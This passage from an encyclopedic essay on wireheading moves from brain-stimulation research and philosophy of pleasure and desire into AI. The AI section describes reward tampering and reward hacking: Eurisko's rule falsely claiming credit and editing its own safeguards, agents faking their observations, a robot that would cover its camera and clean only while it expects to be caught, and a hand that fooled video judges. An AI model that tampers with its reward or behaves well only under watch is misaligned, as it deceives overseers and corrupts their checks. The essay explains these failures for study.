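Rats with unlimited access to the current lived, but unlimited access to these drugs was deadly. Stimulants can poison the body and suppress appetite directly, so a monkey could die without ever choosing the drug over food. Limiting a user's time on the current helps only if the rest of the day is left free for meals.

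### Do people want anything besides pleasure?

The experiments show what a user might stop doing, but not whether he would lose anything he wanted. According to *psychological hedonism*, people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain, and want everything else as a means to them. If this is true, sufficiently pleasant stimulation would fully serve a person's own ends, even if it made him less likely to have descendants.

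The English clergyman Joseph Butler made a classic argument against this theory in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He distinguishes self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires for outside things, such as food, honour or the good of a friend. People enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, he argues, because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure depends on the appetite, so the appetite must come first and be for the food itself. He adds that a person whose only desire was self-love could not be happy, because happiness consists in satisfying particular desires.

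The philosopher Elliott Sober, who named this argument "Butler's stone", points out that a hedonist can agree that a hungry man enjoys his dinner because he wanted food, then ask why he wanted it. Perhaps he wanted pleasure and had learned that food provides it. In that case a desire for pleasure came before the appetite, and the argument does not rule this out.

Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, rejects two possible answers to Sober but thinks Butler's argument is still useful because it blocks an inference that leads many people to believe that we intrinsically desire only pleasure. A natural example is the step from "she enjoyed getting what she wanted" to "the enjoyment was what she wanted". A mother is delighted when her child recovers from an illness because she wanted the child to be well.

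Brain stimulation is a problem for Butler's claim that there "could not be" such pleasure without a prior appetite. Delgado's 11-year-old patient felt good after bursts of current, though he had no earlier appetite for them. It seems, then, that stimulation can produce pleasure without satisfying any desire, and that Butler's argument applies only to ordinary pleasures. But a wirehead gives up those pleasures, so the argument is still relevant to his choice.

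Suppose a man of forty knows that the wire would give him a month of intense pleasure, end his interest in everything else and then let him starve. Many philosophers, though not all, think that what a person has reason to do depends on what he ultimately wants. If they are right, and if hedonism is true and he ultimately wants only pleasure, he should compare the amounts of pleasure. He could otherwise expect to live about forty more years, or 480 months, so the month on the wire would have to contain 480 times as much pleasure as an ordinary month. If a nurse fed him and he lived out the forty years, the wire would only have to be more pleasant than ordinary life, and a hedonist would find it hard to say why he should refuse it. But a hedonist should refuse a wire that produced craving without joy.

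If Butler is right, the man also wants things the wire can't give him, such as his daughter's success at school. His love for her is a reason to refuse even if the current is as pleasant as he hopes. But this reason is only as strong as his attachments, so a lonely man who no longer cares about anything would have much less reason to refuse. He may also be the most likely to want the wire.

### Desire and the reward system

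In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed that desire is part of how the reward system works. The three faces are its connections with action, pleasure and reward. Most philosophers have defined desire by action, so that wanting tea means being disposed to do whatever one believes will get it. In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) recounts Warren Quinn's counterexample of a man who turns on every radio he sees. The man gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it, so it seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. If a wirehead pressed his button without pleasure or any reason he could give, it would be equally hard to say that he was getting what he wanted.

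Schroeder thinks reward is the essential face of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), his theory is that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly, who later developed the theory together, give the example of Juan, who is learning to dance. He steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles, and his brain releases a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again. On their theory, he wants her approval, or whatever else the smile signifies to him.

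Pleasure is a further effect, which for Schroeder represents things going better by the standard of the person's desires. Carolyn Morillo had proposed instead that pleasure is the release of dopamine by the reward system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the evidence that electrodes cause both dopamine release and pleasure fits either view. The finding that rats still liked sugar after losing nearly all their dopamine favors Schroeder's view.

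A wire in Juan's brain could give him the learning signal without the smile. Nothing he wanted would have happened, so on Schroeder's theory any pleasure he felt would misrepresent his situation. He might know that he was alone with a wire in his head and still feel as though things were going well. If he cares about dancing and his partner, he has reason to refuse the wire.

But he would probably learn to want the wire. After enough sessions, the sight of the plug alone might drive the learning signal, and he would then have a real desire that the current satisfied. The theory doesn't settle whether a desire he would acquire only by accepting the wire gives him a reason to accept it. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to act for a reason is to act on an intrinsic desire, but according to the review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they do not claim that people should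 aim to satisfy their desires.

There is also a dispute about how much an addict wants his drug. The reward prediction error is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Arpaly and Schroeder connect desire with the reward received, whereas addiction mainly inflates the reward expected. They conclude that an addict's drive to take the drug is out of proportion to his desire for it, so he deserves less blame for acting on that drive.

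Pober connects desire with expected reward instead, because a desire has to move someone before he gets the thing. He imagines a man who buys a chocolate bar he loved as a child. The man's mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. The original theory implies that he had not really wanted it, whereas Pober thinks he wanted it very much and was disappointed. Likewise, on Pober's view, a wirehead who craved a current he barely enjoyed would want it as much as he craved it. An electrode that triggered the learning signal directly, bypassing the calculations of both expected and actual reward, would not fit either version of the theory neatly.

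Schroeder believes that a hungry child wants a bread roll only as a means of keeping blood sugar and similar quantities at the right level. This implies that a contented, starving wirehead still wants nourishment, because the parts of his brain that monitor these levels would register the shortage. That would help critics of wireheading, but the reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* considers it a stretch to say that this balance is all the child wants for its own sake. The reviewer also objects that some pleasures, such as a nightly bath, are fully expected, so they can't represent an unexpected improvement.

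### Willing, unwilling and wanton wireheads

People can also have desires about their desires, as when a smoker wishes he did not want to smoke. "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, uses such desires to distinguish three drug addicts with irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The wanton may be clever about getting the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be someone who craves it, and he doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

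An unwilling wirehead uses the wire against his will. The woman with the dial seems to have been unwilling when she begged her family to limit her use. A willing wirehead has the will he wants. Frankfurt would say that he uses the wire freely but that his will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whether or not he wanted it to. A wanton has no preference about which of his desires moves him, so he uses the wire neither willingly nor against his will. The agent in Redish's model is a wanton because it only compares the values of two levers.

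Complete motivational collapse would tend to turn people into wantons, because a current that displaced every other interest could also displace a person's interest in what he wants to be like. An unwilling user might then stop protesting after a few weeks, and a visitor could mistake his silence for acceptance when he no longer had any opinion about the wire.

A wirehead who says he is glad of the wire is also hard to interpret. If he praises it while the current is on, the current may reinforce the praise, just as it reinforced the steps of Olds's rat towards a corner of the box. Frankfurt sets no limit on how a person comes to endorse a desire, so this endorsement would count by his account. That seems too generous. It would be better to ask the person whether he wants the wire before the operation, and again after a long period without current. The Dutch doctors did something similar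 when they switched off their manic patient's stimulator and asked him to choose. If someone says yes both times, the wire probably does serve his ends, but a yes given only while the current is on is very weak evidence of that.

### Could a whole society decline?

The wire might suit each person who chose it and still do great harm if millions of people did. Turchin thinks it very unlikely that this technology alone would directly cause human extinction. He is more concerned that it could lower birth rates and lead people to neglect themselves, and so contribute to a collapse that later ended in extinction. (His introduction repeats the story that Olds and Milner's rats died from pressing the lever, though he corrects it later in the essay.)

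He describes what a catastrophic form of wireheading would be like. People could spread it as pure knowledge or make it from easily available materials. It would be simple to use, draw people towards ever higher doses and give them a motive to recruit others. It would also have to look harmless at first, since people would avoid it if it killed quickly. If it killed very slowly, society would have time to adapt. It would also have to overwhelm the police and public health campaigns.

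A surgical electrode meets few of these conditions. Turchin puts the price of deep brain stimulation at $30,000 to $50,000 and the risk of a brain haemorrhage at 3 per cent. A body in an armchair would also deter most people. He worries more about later technology, such as implants that owners could adjust, stimulation from outside the skull, and home-grown yeast that produces opioids. These might make access cheap, but they wouldn't necessarily be as hard to resist as electrical stimulation of the strongest reward sites.

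A population need not shrink even if the wire is popular. Suppose that one person in ten in every generation takes it up and has no children. If the other women have 2.1 children each, about enough to keep a population steady without the wire, numbers will fall by a tenth per generation and by about two thirds after ten generations. But if they have 2.3 children each, the population will hold steady. It will decline only if many people take up the wire and everyone else has too few extra children to make up the difference. Turchin also gives some grounds for optimism, since most people never try hard drugs that they could easily obtain, and most prefer a variety of pleasures to pressing one button.

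The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006), in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, applies a similar idea to aliens. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had met any. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and a species able to travel between them could colonise it in a few million years. Miller suggests that intelligent aliens become addicted to computer games instead. Evolved minds can't pursue survival and reproduction directly, he argues, so they pursue cues such as tasty food and attractive mates. Technology then supplies the cues without the results, and it develops faster than minds can evolve resistance. In his account, most intelligent species gradually die out as they devote more to their pleasures and less to their children.

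His argument requires only that making and enjoying games take the place of raising children and exploring space, which could happen without anyone losing motivation. The graduates he complains about, who design games instead of rockets, may be as ambitious as any engineer.

The temptation can explain why we see no aliens only if it stops almost every civilisation. If a thousand civilisations each had a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that none escaped would be about 1 in 23,000. Miller describes how some might escape. If self-control is partly inherited, the lineages that resist will have more children and take over the planet, much as Niven imagined with the wire. Turchin doubts the explanation for a similar reason. He expects natural selection, given enough time, to favour minds guided less by reward and more by rules.

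On Miller's own account, then, entertainment might only delay a species' expansion into space. A delay of a hundred thousand years would make little difference to a process that takes millions. His explanation works only if nearly all species die out before their resistant lineages take over, or if those lineages stay at home. He imagines the lineages eventually making contact with one another, but he also describes them as practical people devoted to raising children, and such people might see no reason to build a starship.

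## Could a wirehead's life be a good one?

Many people would pity a wirehead even if nobody starved, the work got done and the population held steady. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked what that pity is based on. He was a utilitarian, who believed that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and he used the example of Olds and Milner's rats to test which consequences a utilitarian should call good. He set out his version of the theory in *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1961) and revised it for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he shared with Bernard Williams, a critic of the theory.

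### Smart's electrode operator

Jeremy Bentham thought that only the amount of pleasure mattered, so that pushpin, a children's game, was as good as poetry if people enjoyed it as much. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Smart pointed out that Bentham and Mill would usually give the same advice. People get bored of pushpin, but they can enjoy poetry all their lives, and it may make them more useful to others. Bentham could therefore recommend poetry too, because it leads to more pleasure later. To find a case where the two views disagree, Smart needed a crude pleasure with no bad effects.

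Smart imagined "a bald-headed man with a number of electrodes protruding from his skull", one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. His first reaction was that men were made for higher things, though he knew that evolution hadn't made them for anything. He then considered the practical objections. The current might not ruin a person's health as too much drink does. The user might neglect everything else, and humanity might die out if everyone did, so Smart imagined a man who does his full share at the office and spends only a few hours at the switch each evening. He also imagined a society where medicine and farming have improved so much that most people can spend most of their time this way without hunger or disease. He concluded that a pure hedonist would have to call this the society we had been striving for.

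Smart is sure that the electrode operator is contented and enjoying himself. He is less sure that the man is happy, because he thinks that calling someone happy also expresses approval. The speaker must be content with the idea of the other person being in that state, and of being in it himself. Most people today want other things, such as writing a book or getting into a cricket team. They would be dismayed to learn that they would become electrode operators tomorrow, even if they knew that they would be perfectly satisfied from then on. Conversely, a man may run for a bus to the dentist even though he knows he will soon wish he had missed it.

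On this account, an electrode operator can call himself happy and his neighbour can deny it without either being wrong about the facts. Smart calls this an ultimate difference in attitude. This difference is a weak objection to wireheading, since it gives no reason to prefer the neighbour's attitude, and if everyone used the electrode, nobody would be left to disapprove. People may also use "happy" less strictly than Smart supposed. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, found that judgements about who is "happy" or has a "good life" depend far more on the person's state of mind than on outward conditions.

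Smart assumed that the current was pleasant because the rats learned to press for it, which is poor evidence if wanting and liking are separate. He also borrowed Gilbert Ryle's suggestion that to enjoy yourself is to do what you want to be doing and not want to do anything else. A wirehead who felt an overpowering craving but no joy would fit that description. Most of the philosophical debate assumes that the stimulation feels good, and without that assumption a hedonist has no reason to defend the wirehead's life.

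### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. He imagines a machine whose user chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two years. While plugged in, the user thinks the experiences are really happening. Other people can plug in too, so the user needn't stay out to look after them.

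Nozick gives three reasons to refuse the machine. People want to do things, such as write a novel, not just experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty. Finally, the machine limits them to a world made by other people, with no contact with any deeper reality. To meet these objections, he imagines one further machine that would give the user any character he liked, and another that would produce in the real world whatever results the user would have achieved. Nozick still finds these machines disturbing because they live people's lives for them.

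Nozick's reasons count against spending a whole life on the wire, but hardly at all against occasional use. A man who sits under the wire all day is worse off than the experience machine's user on the first two counts. He neither writes a novel nor has the experience of writing one. But Smart's evening user can write his novel during the day, and his friends know whether he is kind. He also lives in the same world as everyone else, though he may ignore it while the current is on. Nozick himself wrote in 1989 that the machine's pleasures might be quite acceptable in limited doses.

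The experience machine offers a rich imagined life, while the wire offers only a bare feeling. Someone might refuse them for different reasons, the machine because its life isn't real and the wire because it would be dull. Surveys about the machine are therefore limited evidence about wireheading.

### What people say they would choose

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, published the results of asking Nozick's question in reverse. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, apologises for a mix-up and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like him to unplug you.

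De Brigard gave each version of the story to about two dozen students. In one version, they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. In another, they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half chose to stay. In a third, they learned only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay.

The prison result isn't surprising, since almost anyone would give up some reality to avoid jail. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives 13 per cent as the share who left in the whole reversal, but that figure comes from the prison version alone.) The Monaco result is more interesting because half of the students chose to stay, even though people who cared about pleasure and people who cared about reality both had good reason to leave. With groups this small, the true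 figure could easily be 20 points higher or lower. De Brigard attributes the result to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are. Basil Smith suggested that people also stay because leaving would mean losing everyone they know.

Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that reversing the choice doesn't remove the bias either, but only makes it favour the machine instead of reality.

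Dan Weijers tried to make the choice neutral in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He gave questionnaires to first-year students in marketing and philosophy. About 84 per cent of the 79 who read Nozick's own story preferred reality. Others read about Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. About 55 per cent of 77 students said the machine would be best for Boris from now on.

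Weijers developed the Boris scenario from Nozick's story in steps, and *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports the effect of each. Removing distracting details raised support for the machine by 16 points. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself added 12 points, as did giving the stranger a life already divided between the machine and reality. Only the last step was meant to isolate status quo bias, so this bias may explain less of the original refusal to plug in than De Brigard's results suggest.

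Many people also refuse for reasons that Nozick's story rules out. In Weijers's test of the original story, a third of those who rejected the machine worried about things like the machine breaking down. Philosophers did no better in Guido Löhr's study, *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, which found similar mistakes in 46 per cent of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

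Rowland thought the Boris story made the machine so much more enjoyable than reality that a person could value both pleasure and reality and still choose the machine. He changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people then chose real life for him. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, calls this a "freebie problem". If Boris loses no happiness by choosing reality, anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it for him. Rowland's participants also couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most explained that reality matters in itself. The study is decent evidence that people value reality a little, but it can't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

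Weijers later returned to Smith's point about relationships. When he offered a private machine to 140 Americans, 42 per cent said that accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent accepted. In both cases, the machine would have supplied convincing and improved copies of these people. Much of what people mean by "reality" seems to be the particular people in it. A hedonist could attribute the difference to guilt at leaving them, but people could equally want their actual friends and not just the feeling of having them.

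Two other experiments tested scenarios closer to wireheading. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people would accept an experience machine, but 53 per cent would accept a pill that made them feel much better without changing what they perceived. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, described a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives constant, heroin-like pleasure without simulating a life. Only 5.3 per cent of her participants, at a Chinese university, thought this was a good future that people should try to bring about.

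The pill and the machine both provide pleasure without false events, yet the pill was ten times as popular. The questions differed, since Inglis asked about everyone's future rather than a personal choice. But the pill also lets a person get on with ordinary life, while the machine replaces it. Smart's evening user differs from Owen Jennison in his armchair in the same way. People may object less to artificial pleasure itself than to a life that contains nothing else.

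### What would make the life good?

Hedonism about well-being is the view that a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Psychological hedonism is a different theory, about what people want. A hedonist about well-being should think that an hour of really pleasant stimulation is one of the best hours a person can have, and should have no objection to a lifetime of it if the user is safe and fed.

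Hedonists can explain why other people feel revulsion at wireheading. Smart remarks that a child who got an electric shock with every taste of cheese would come to find cheese disgusting. He uses the example to explain why people hate the thought of a harmless sadist, but it applies equally well to the wirehead. Most people have heard of addicts who ruined themselves, so their disgust may persist even when a philosopher stipulates that this user is healthy and goes to work.

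They also have a positive argument, which Bramble begins in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* from the idea that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects that being's experience. If a friend's betrayal is never discovered and never changes how anything feels, it is hard to say what harm it did. Bramble's hedonism may not favour wireheading, though, because he also argues that pleasures which only repeat earlier ones add nothing to a life. On that view the wirehead gets most of the benefit in the first session. This seems too strong, because the tenth hour of the same toothache surely still harms the sufferer, and it would be odd to treat pleasure differently.

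Desire theories hold instead that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what he wants. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) repeats an example by the philosopher Fred Feldman, whose character Stoicus wants peace and quiet with no sensory pleasure, and gets it. His life seems to go well, although a hedonist would find little good in it. Desires can also be very specific. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) describes a hypothetical person who asks a future brain device to bring back the first bite of a Twinkie he ate at age four. A jolt of pleasure, or even the right sweetness, would not satisfy that desire.

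A desire theorist can say that the wire doesn't give a man what he wants if he wants to raise his daughter and see her do well. The difficulty is that after the operation he may want only the current, and get it thousands of times a day. Derek Parfit described a similar case in 1984, in which someone gives you a drug that brings no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and then supplies you for life. If well-being were simply the total of satisfied desires, the drug would improve your life enormously, which is absurd.

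Parfit's remedy is to count only desires about one's life as a whole, and few people want a life of creating cravings in order to satisfy them. But someone converted to wireheading may sincerely want that life. Other desire theorists ask what he would want if he were fully informed. But to be fully informed about the wire, he might have to try it, and trying it could change what he wants. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) questions the usual view that desire theories escape Nozick's objection, because some people do want to plug in and these theories seem to imply that they should.

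Objective-list theories avoid this problem. They hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Nozick moved in this direction in 1989, when he wrote that being connected to reality is important "whether or not we desire it". A full-time wirehead would have almost nothing on the list except pleasure, so his life would be a poor one even if he never regretted it. Someone who used the wire only in the evenings could have everything on the list, and because most lists include pleasure, the wire might make a good life slightly better.

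The usual objection is that such a theory implies a man's life can be bad even if he feels nothing wrong and wants nothing more. Its defenders can reply that people already think this way about those they love. Nozick asks whether parents would wish their child a happy life in which her friends only pretended to admire her work and her husband secretly had affairs, and few would. This example is more persuasive against deception than against wireheading, which involves none. But most parents wouldn't wish a child a lifetime on the wire either, presumably because of all she would miss.

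The three theories therefore differ mainly on the full-time user who has no regrets. A life that includes two hours of stimulation in the evening can be good under all three, provided that the stimulation is pleasant and the user can stop.

### Does it look different to the wirehead?

In *What's Wrong with Being a Wirehead?*, the American writer Lincoln Cannon (2013) appears at first to defend wireheading. He argues that everyone wants lasting, intense pleasure by definition, because pleasure is the experience of satisfying wants. He says a person can still refuse the wire, because one part of a person may want what another part doesn't. But he thinks someone already on the wire would see nothing wrong with it, or not enough to matter, and would find life without it pointless.

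The definition is wrong if people can crave things they don't enjoy, and a child who gets an unexpected treat can be pleased without having wanted it first. Cannon's point about perspective is better, and resembles Smart's. He still doesn't recommend the wire. He thinks a user would lose family, friends and eventually life, and he repeats the story that rats press until they die. He urges readers to decide against the wire now, since they will hardly be able to later, which is another reason to ask people about it before the operation.

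### Gradients of bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering but doesn't want people to become wireheads. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using drugs and genetic engineering to raise everyone's ordinary well-being far above today's level. He rejects uniform bliss, because people who always felt equally wonderful would have no reason to respond to anything, bring up children or notice mistakes. He wants gradients of well-being instead, so that good news would still feel better than bad news but even the worst days would be pleasant.

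Suppose a person's experiences now range from −10 to +10, and Pearce's treatment adds 80 to all of them. An evening alone that was worth 2 becomes worth 82, and a party that was worth 5 becomes worth 85. The party is still better by 3. The same holds for learning, at least in the standard model of reward prediction error. If every moment brings an extra reward c for as long as the agent lives, the agent comes to value every situation more highly by c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. The new error is:

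δ′ = (r + c) + γ[V(s′) + c/(1 − γ)] − [V(s) + c/(1 − γ)] = δ

The extra terms cancel, so once the agent has got used to the higher level of reward, it learns from surprises just as it did before. It might even take better care of itself, because it would lose more reward by dying. But if a wire gives the same maximum reward whatever happens, no action is better than any other.

This supports Pearce's claim that a high level of happiness need not destroy motivation. Some people are unusually cheerful by temperament and still hold jobs and raise families, which is better evidence for this than an equation. The equation assumes that the brain can add 80 without shrinking the differences. If brain cells can signal only a limited range of pleasure, then 82 and 85 might feel nearly the same, and people would choose more carelessly, as Frederik Pohl's contented gum-chewers did to a mild degree.

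Gradients of well-being preserve motivation only while people cannot easily change how they feel. Someone whose happiness falls to 75 after losing a job could look for another one or, if the treatment comes with a dial, turn his happiness up to 95. Pearce's genetic changes would give people no such dial, but a later implant might. People would then again be tempted to raise their mood directly instead of dealing with the problem that lowered it, though they would be happier to begin with.

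Andrés Gómez Emilsson, who writes the blog Qualia Computing, has proposed a way to give wireheads some protection against getting stuck in one kind of pleasure. He distinguishes three kinds of euphoria: fast, as from exercise or stimulants; slow, as from opioids or a hug; and spiritual. He would rewire the brain so that each kind gradually weakened its own appeal and made the next easier to reach. His imaginary couple, Link and Leona, work with great zest in the morning, explore strange and creative states of mind in the afternoon and relax completely at night. They are always happy but never feel compelled to stay in one state.

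The proposal restores satiation to a reward that lacks it. It also lets its users support themselves, which matters because Gómez Emilsson fears that blissful people who produce nothing will lose out to miserable ones who work harder. But Link and Leona's moods follow a daily cycle, and a crisis may come during the wrong phase. The proposal also depends on their leaving the cycle alone. A person enjoying the fast phase may see no reason for it to end at noon, and the woman with the dial shows how far a patient may go to alter a device that limits her. Gómez Emilsson doesn't explain what would stop Leona from doing the same.

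It is also unclear why a hedonist should want gradients. A constant 100 contains more pleasure than a range from 70 to 90, and if machines could feed and protect everyone, the dips would serve no purpose. For someone who thinks that more pleasure is always better, Pearce's objection to uniform bliss is then only practical, and the case of Smart's electrode operators becomes a problem again once the machines are good enough. Pearce can resist this because he puts ending suffering before maximising pleasure. A person who feels 70 isn't suffering, so on this view nobody is obliged to raise him to 100.

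Critics who care about more than pleasure have less to object to in Pearce's future than in the wire, since its people would have real friends, real work and true beliefs. They would still question whether people's feelings fit the events in their lives. Nozick wrote that people want a life "that happiness is a fitting response to". A father on Pearce's scale who buried his daughter might drop from 85 to 70. The drop would be enough to make him protect his other children, and Pearce could say that nothing useful about grief had been lost. But the father would feel better at the funeral than almost anyone alive today feels at a wedding, and many parents would not want that for themselves.

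## How did the word come to be used of artificial agents?

Writers on AI now use "wireheading" to describe something that Eurisko, a computer program at Stanford, did about twenty years before the earliest dated use of the word for a machine. Eurisko looked for new ideas in fields such as naval war games and chip design, using rules of thumb that it could also rewrite. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, every concept had a score called Worth, up to a maximum of 1,000, and a slot for the name of its creator. At first all the slots contained the name of the programmer, Douglas Lenat, but as Eurisko ran, more and more of them contained the names of its own rules.

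One of the first rules that Eurisko wrote for itself, H59, soon had nearly the highest score possible. Lenat (1983) recalls in *EURISKO* that his team was excited but could not at first see what the rule was doing so well. H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko produced a valuable conjecture. This was hard to prevent, because the rules could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard. The team finally put a small part of the code where the program could not change it.

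Eurisko favoured high-scoring rules, and H59 scored highly because it took credit it had not earned. H59 had no desire for a high score and could not imagine the future or compare plans. A machine can therefore end up wireheading even though no part of it seeks reward.

### The idea and the word

In *Superintelligences' motivation*, a message to an internet mailing list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) imagined a superintelligence that completely understood its own workings and could rewire them at will. If its makers promised it pleasure for solving a hard physics problem, and pleasure was its ultimate goal, it would switch the pleasure on directly and ignore the physics. Bostrom's remedy was to make solving the problem its goal. It would then have no reason to make itself feel pleased or believe that it had succeeded, because neither would solve the problem.

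The economist Robin Hanson (1997) suggested another remedy, in which the system would want to do what its makers ask and also want to keep wanting to. He credited the idea to Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. In a reply the next day, Bostrom agreed that a system might value keeping its own motives unchanged.

Bostrom had the idea but did not use the word. The earliest securely dated use for AI is in a near-book-length essay on how to build benevolent machines, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at the Singularity Institute, released on 15 June 2001. Earlier drafts had circulated, so people may have been using the word this way by 2000, but there is no dated example from that year. How the word passed from fiction to AI is also undocumented. Africa and Ting trace the term to the experiments on rats, but Olds and Milner never used it, and it was already science-fiction slang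 for Niven's characters addicted to electric current.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used the word to attack an argument he called "the wirehead fallacy". According to this argument, whatever a mind uses to register success will become its real goal, so a mind that counted the goals it had achieved would fill whole solar systems with memory to store a bigger number. Yudkowsky replied that, by the same reasoning, the mind could more easily just believe that the number was bigger, and then just believe that it believed this. His main objection was that a mind chooses between futures by its present goals. If it foresaw a future in which it had stopped helping people and was full of artificial pleasure, it would want to avoid that future.

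The question about the counter doesn't show that a real system would leave it alone. Yudkowsky himself classed Eurisko's credit-stealing rule as wireheading, and he thought that sealing off part of the code would work only while a machine was fairly unintelligent.

Steve Omohundro made a similar case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible and which keeps count of its wins in memory. It could raise the count without playing. But if it correctly represents what a game and a win are, it will predict that changing the count wins no games and leave the count alone. Omohundro concluded that such systems would work hard to avoid becoming wireheads.

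In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave idealised agents a "delusion box" that let them alter their own observations of the world. An agent that maximised reward would use the box to give itself the highest reward, and so would an agent with a fixed goal if it judged success by what it observed. Only an agent that sought knowledge behaved as its designers would expect, because it could learn nothing from invented observations.

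By 2014 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published a survey of the subject, *Utility Function Security in Artificially Intelligent Agents*. It shows a picture of a rat stimulating its own brain beside one of a wireheaded man, then discusses the same problem in machines. Yampolskiy concluded that the problem was still unsolved for sufficiently capable systems, although many people expected such systems to choose not to wirehead.

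### A robot, a camera and a dirty floor

Omohundro and Ring and Orseau reached different conclusions mainly because their agents judged plans differently. Suppose a cleaning robot gets its reward from a camera that rates the floor from 0 to 1 at every step. The robot discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, so a steady score of x is worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x, in total. It has three plans:

| Plan | Camera's ratings | Floor in view | Whole floor |
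|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Push the dirt out of the camera's view | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4 |
| Cover the lens with a photograph of a clean floor | 10 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that maximises the ratings covers the lens. Cleaning for one step first would lower its total from 10 to 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. Africa and Ting prove that this holds generally. Suppose one action is always available and always brings the maximum reward of 1, while doing the intended task never brings more than some smaller amount r. Delaying that action by one step then lowers the total by at least 1 − r, however much weight the agent gives to future rewards.

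A robot whose goal is a clean floor uses the last column instead. It predicts what each plan would do to the room and chooses to clean, because covering the lens would leave the floor filthy. It may also foresee that the photograph would give it a perfect rating, but ratings don't affect its choice.

Bill Hibbard called this kind of goal a *model-based utility function* in 2012. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates it with a man deciding whether to take methamphetamine. He predicts that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, and he refuses because he values both now. The method depends on an accurate picture of the world. The paper adds that a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair, but it treats such errors as a much simpler problem than wireheading. The method also requires somebody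 to give the machine a goal about the world, which is harder than connecting a camera.

The proof depends on the tampering always being available. If the owner notices the photograph and switches the robot off after one step, covering the lens is worth 1 and cleaning is worth 8. A robot that cared only about ratings would clean the floor for as long as it expected to be caught, and its owner could easily mistake it for one that wanted a clean room.

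### Tampering and bad specification

The robot's second plan, pushing the dirt out of view, differs from covering the lens because the camera still correctly rates what it can see. The fault lies with whoever decided to rate only that part of the floor. A robot that judged plans by the predicted state of the floor in view would never cover the lens, but it would still push the dirt out of view. Judging plans by their predicted results therefore protects against tampering, but not against a badly chosen goal.

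Researchers call any exploitation of a flawed reward *reward hacking*. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as the special case in which the agent interferes with the measurement, because the remedies differ. A designer can fix a bad specification by describing the task better, but has to keep the agent away from the signal to prevent tampering. Companies have both problems. *The Wirehead Problem* compares wireheading to accounting fraud that raises a firm's share price, which is a form of tampering. A manager who cancels useful research to meet a quarterly target exploits a bad target without falsifying the accounts.

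Popular writers often ignore the distinction. The Next Web (2021) applies "wireheading" to agents that find ways to "cheat" a game for reward. In the best-known case, which OpenAI reported in 2016, a boat in a racing game circled a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets without finishing the course. The score was accurate, so the problem was a badly specified reward rather than wireheading.

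Some cases are hard to classify. In a 2017 experiment, people judged a robot hand from video, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. It made the picture misleading without touching the camera. Africa and Ting's formal definition doesn't settle the matter. It counts an action as honest work if it affects the observation only by changing the state of the world, but whoever writes the model decides whether a hand in front of a lens belongs to the world or to the measuring device.

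### Does a trained system want its reward?

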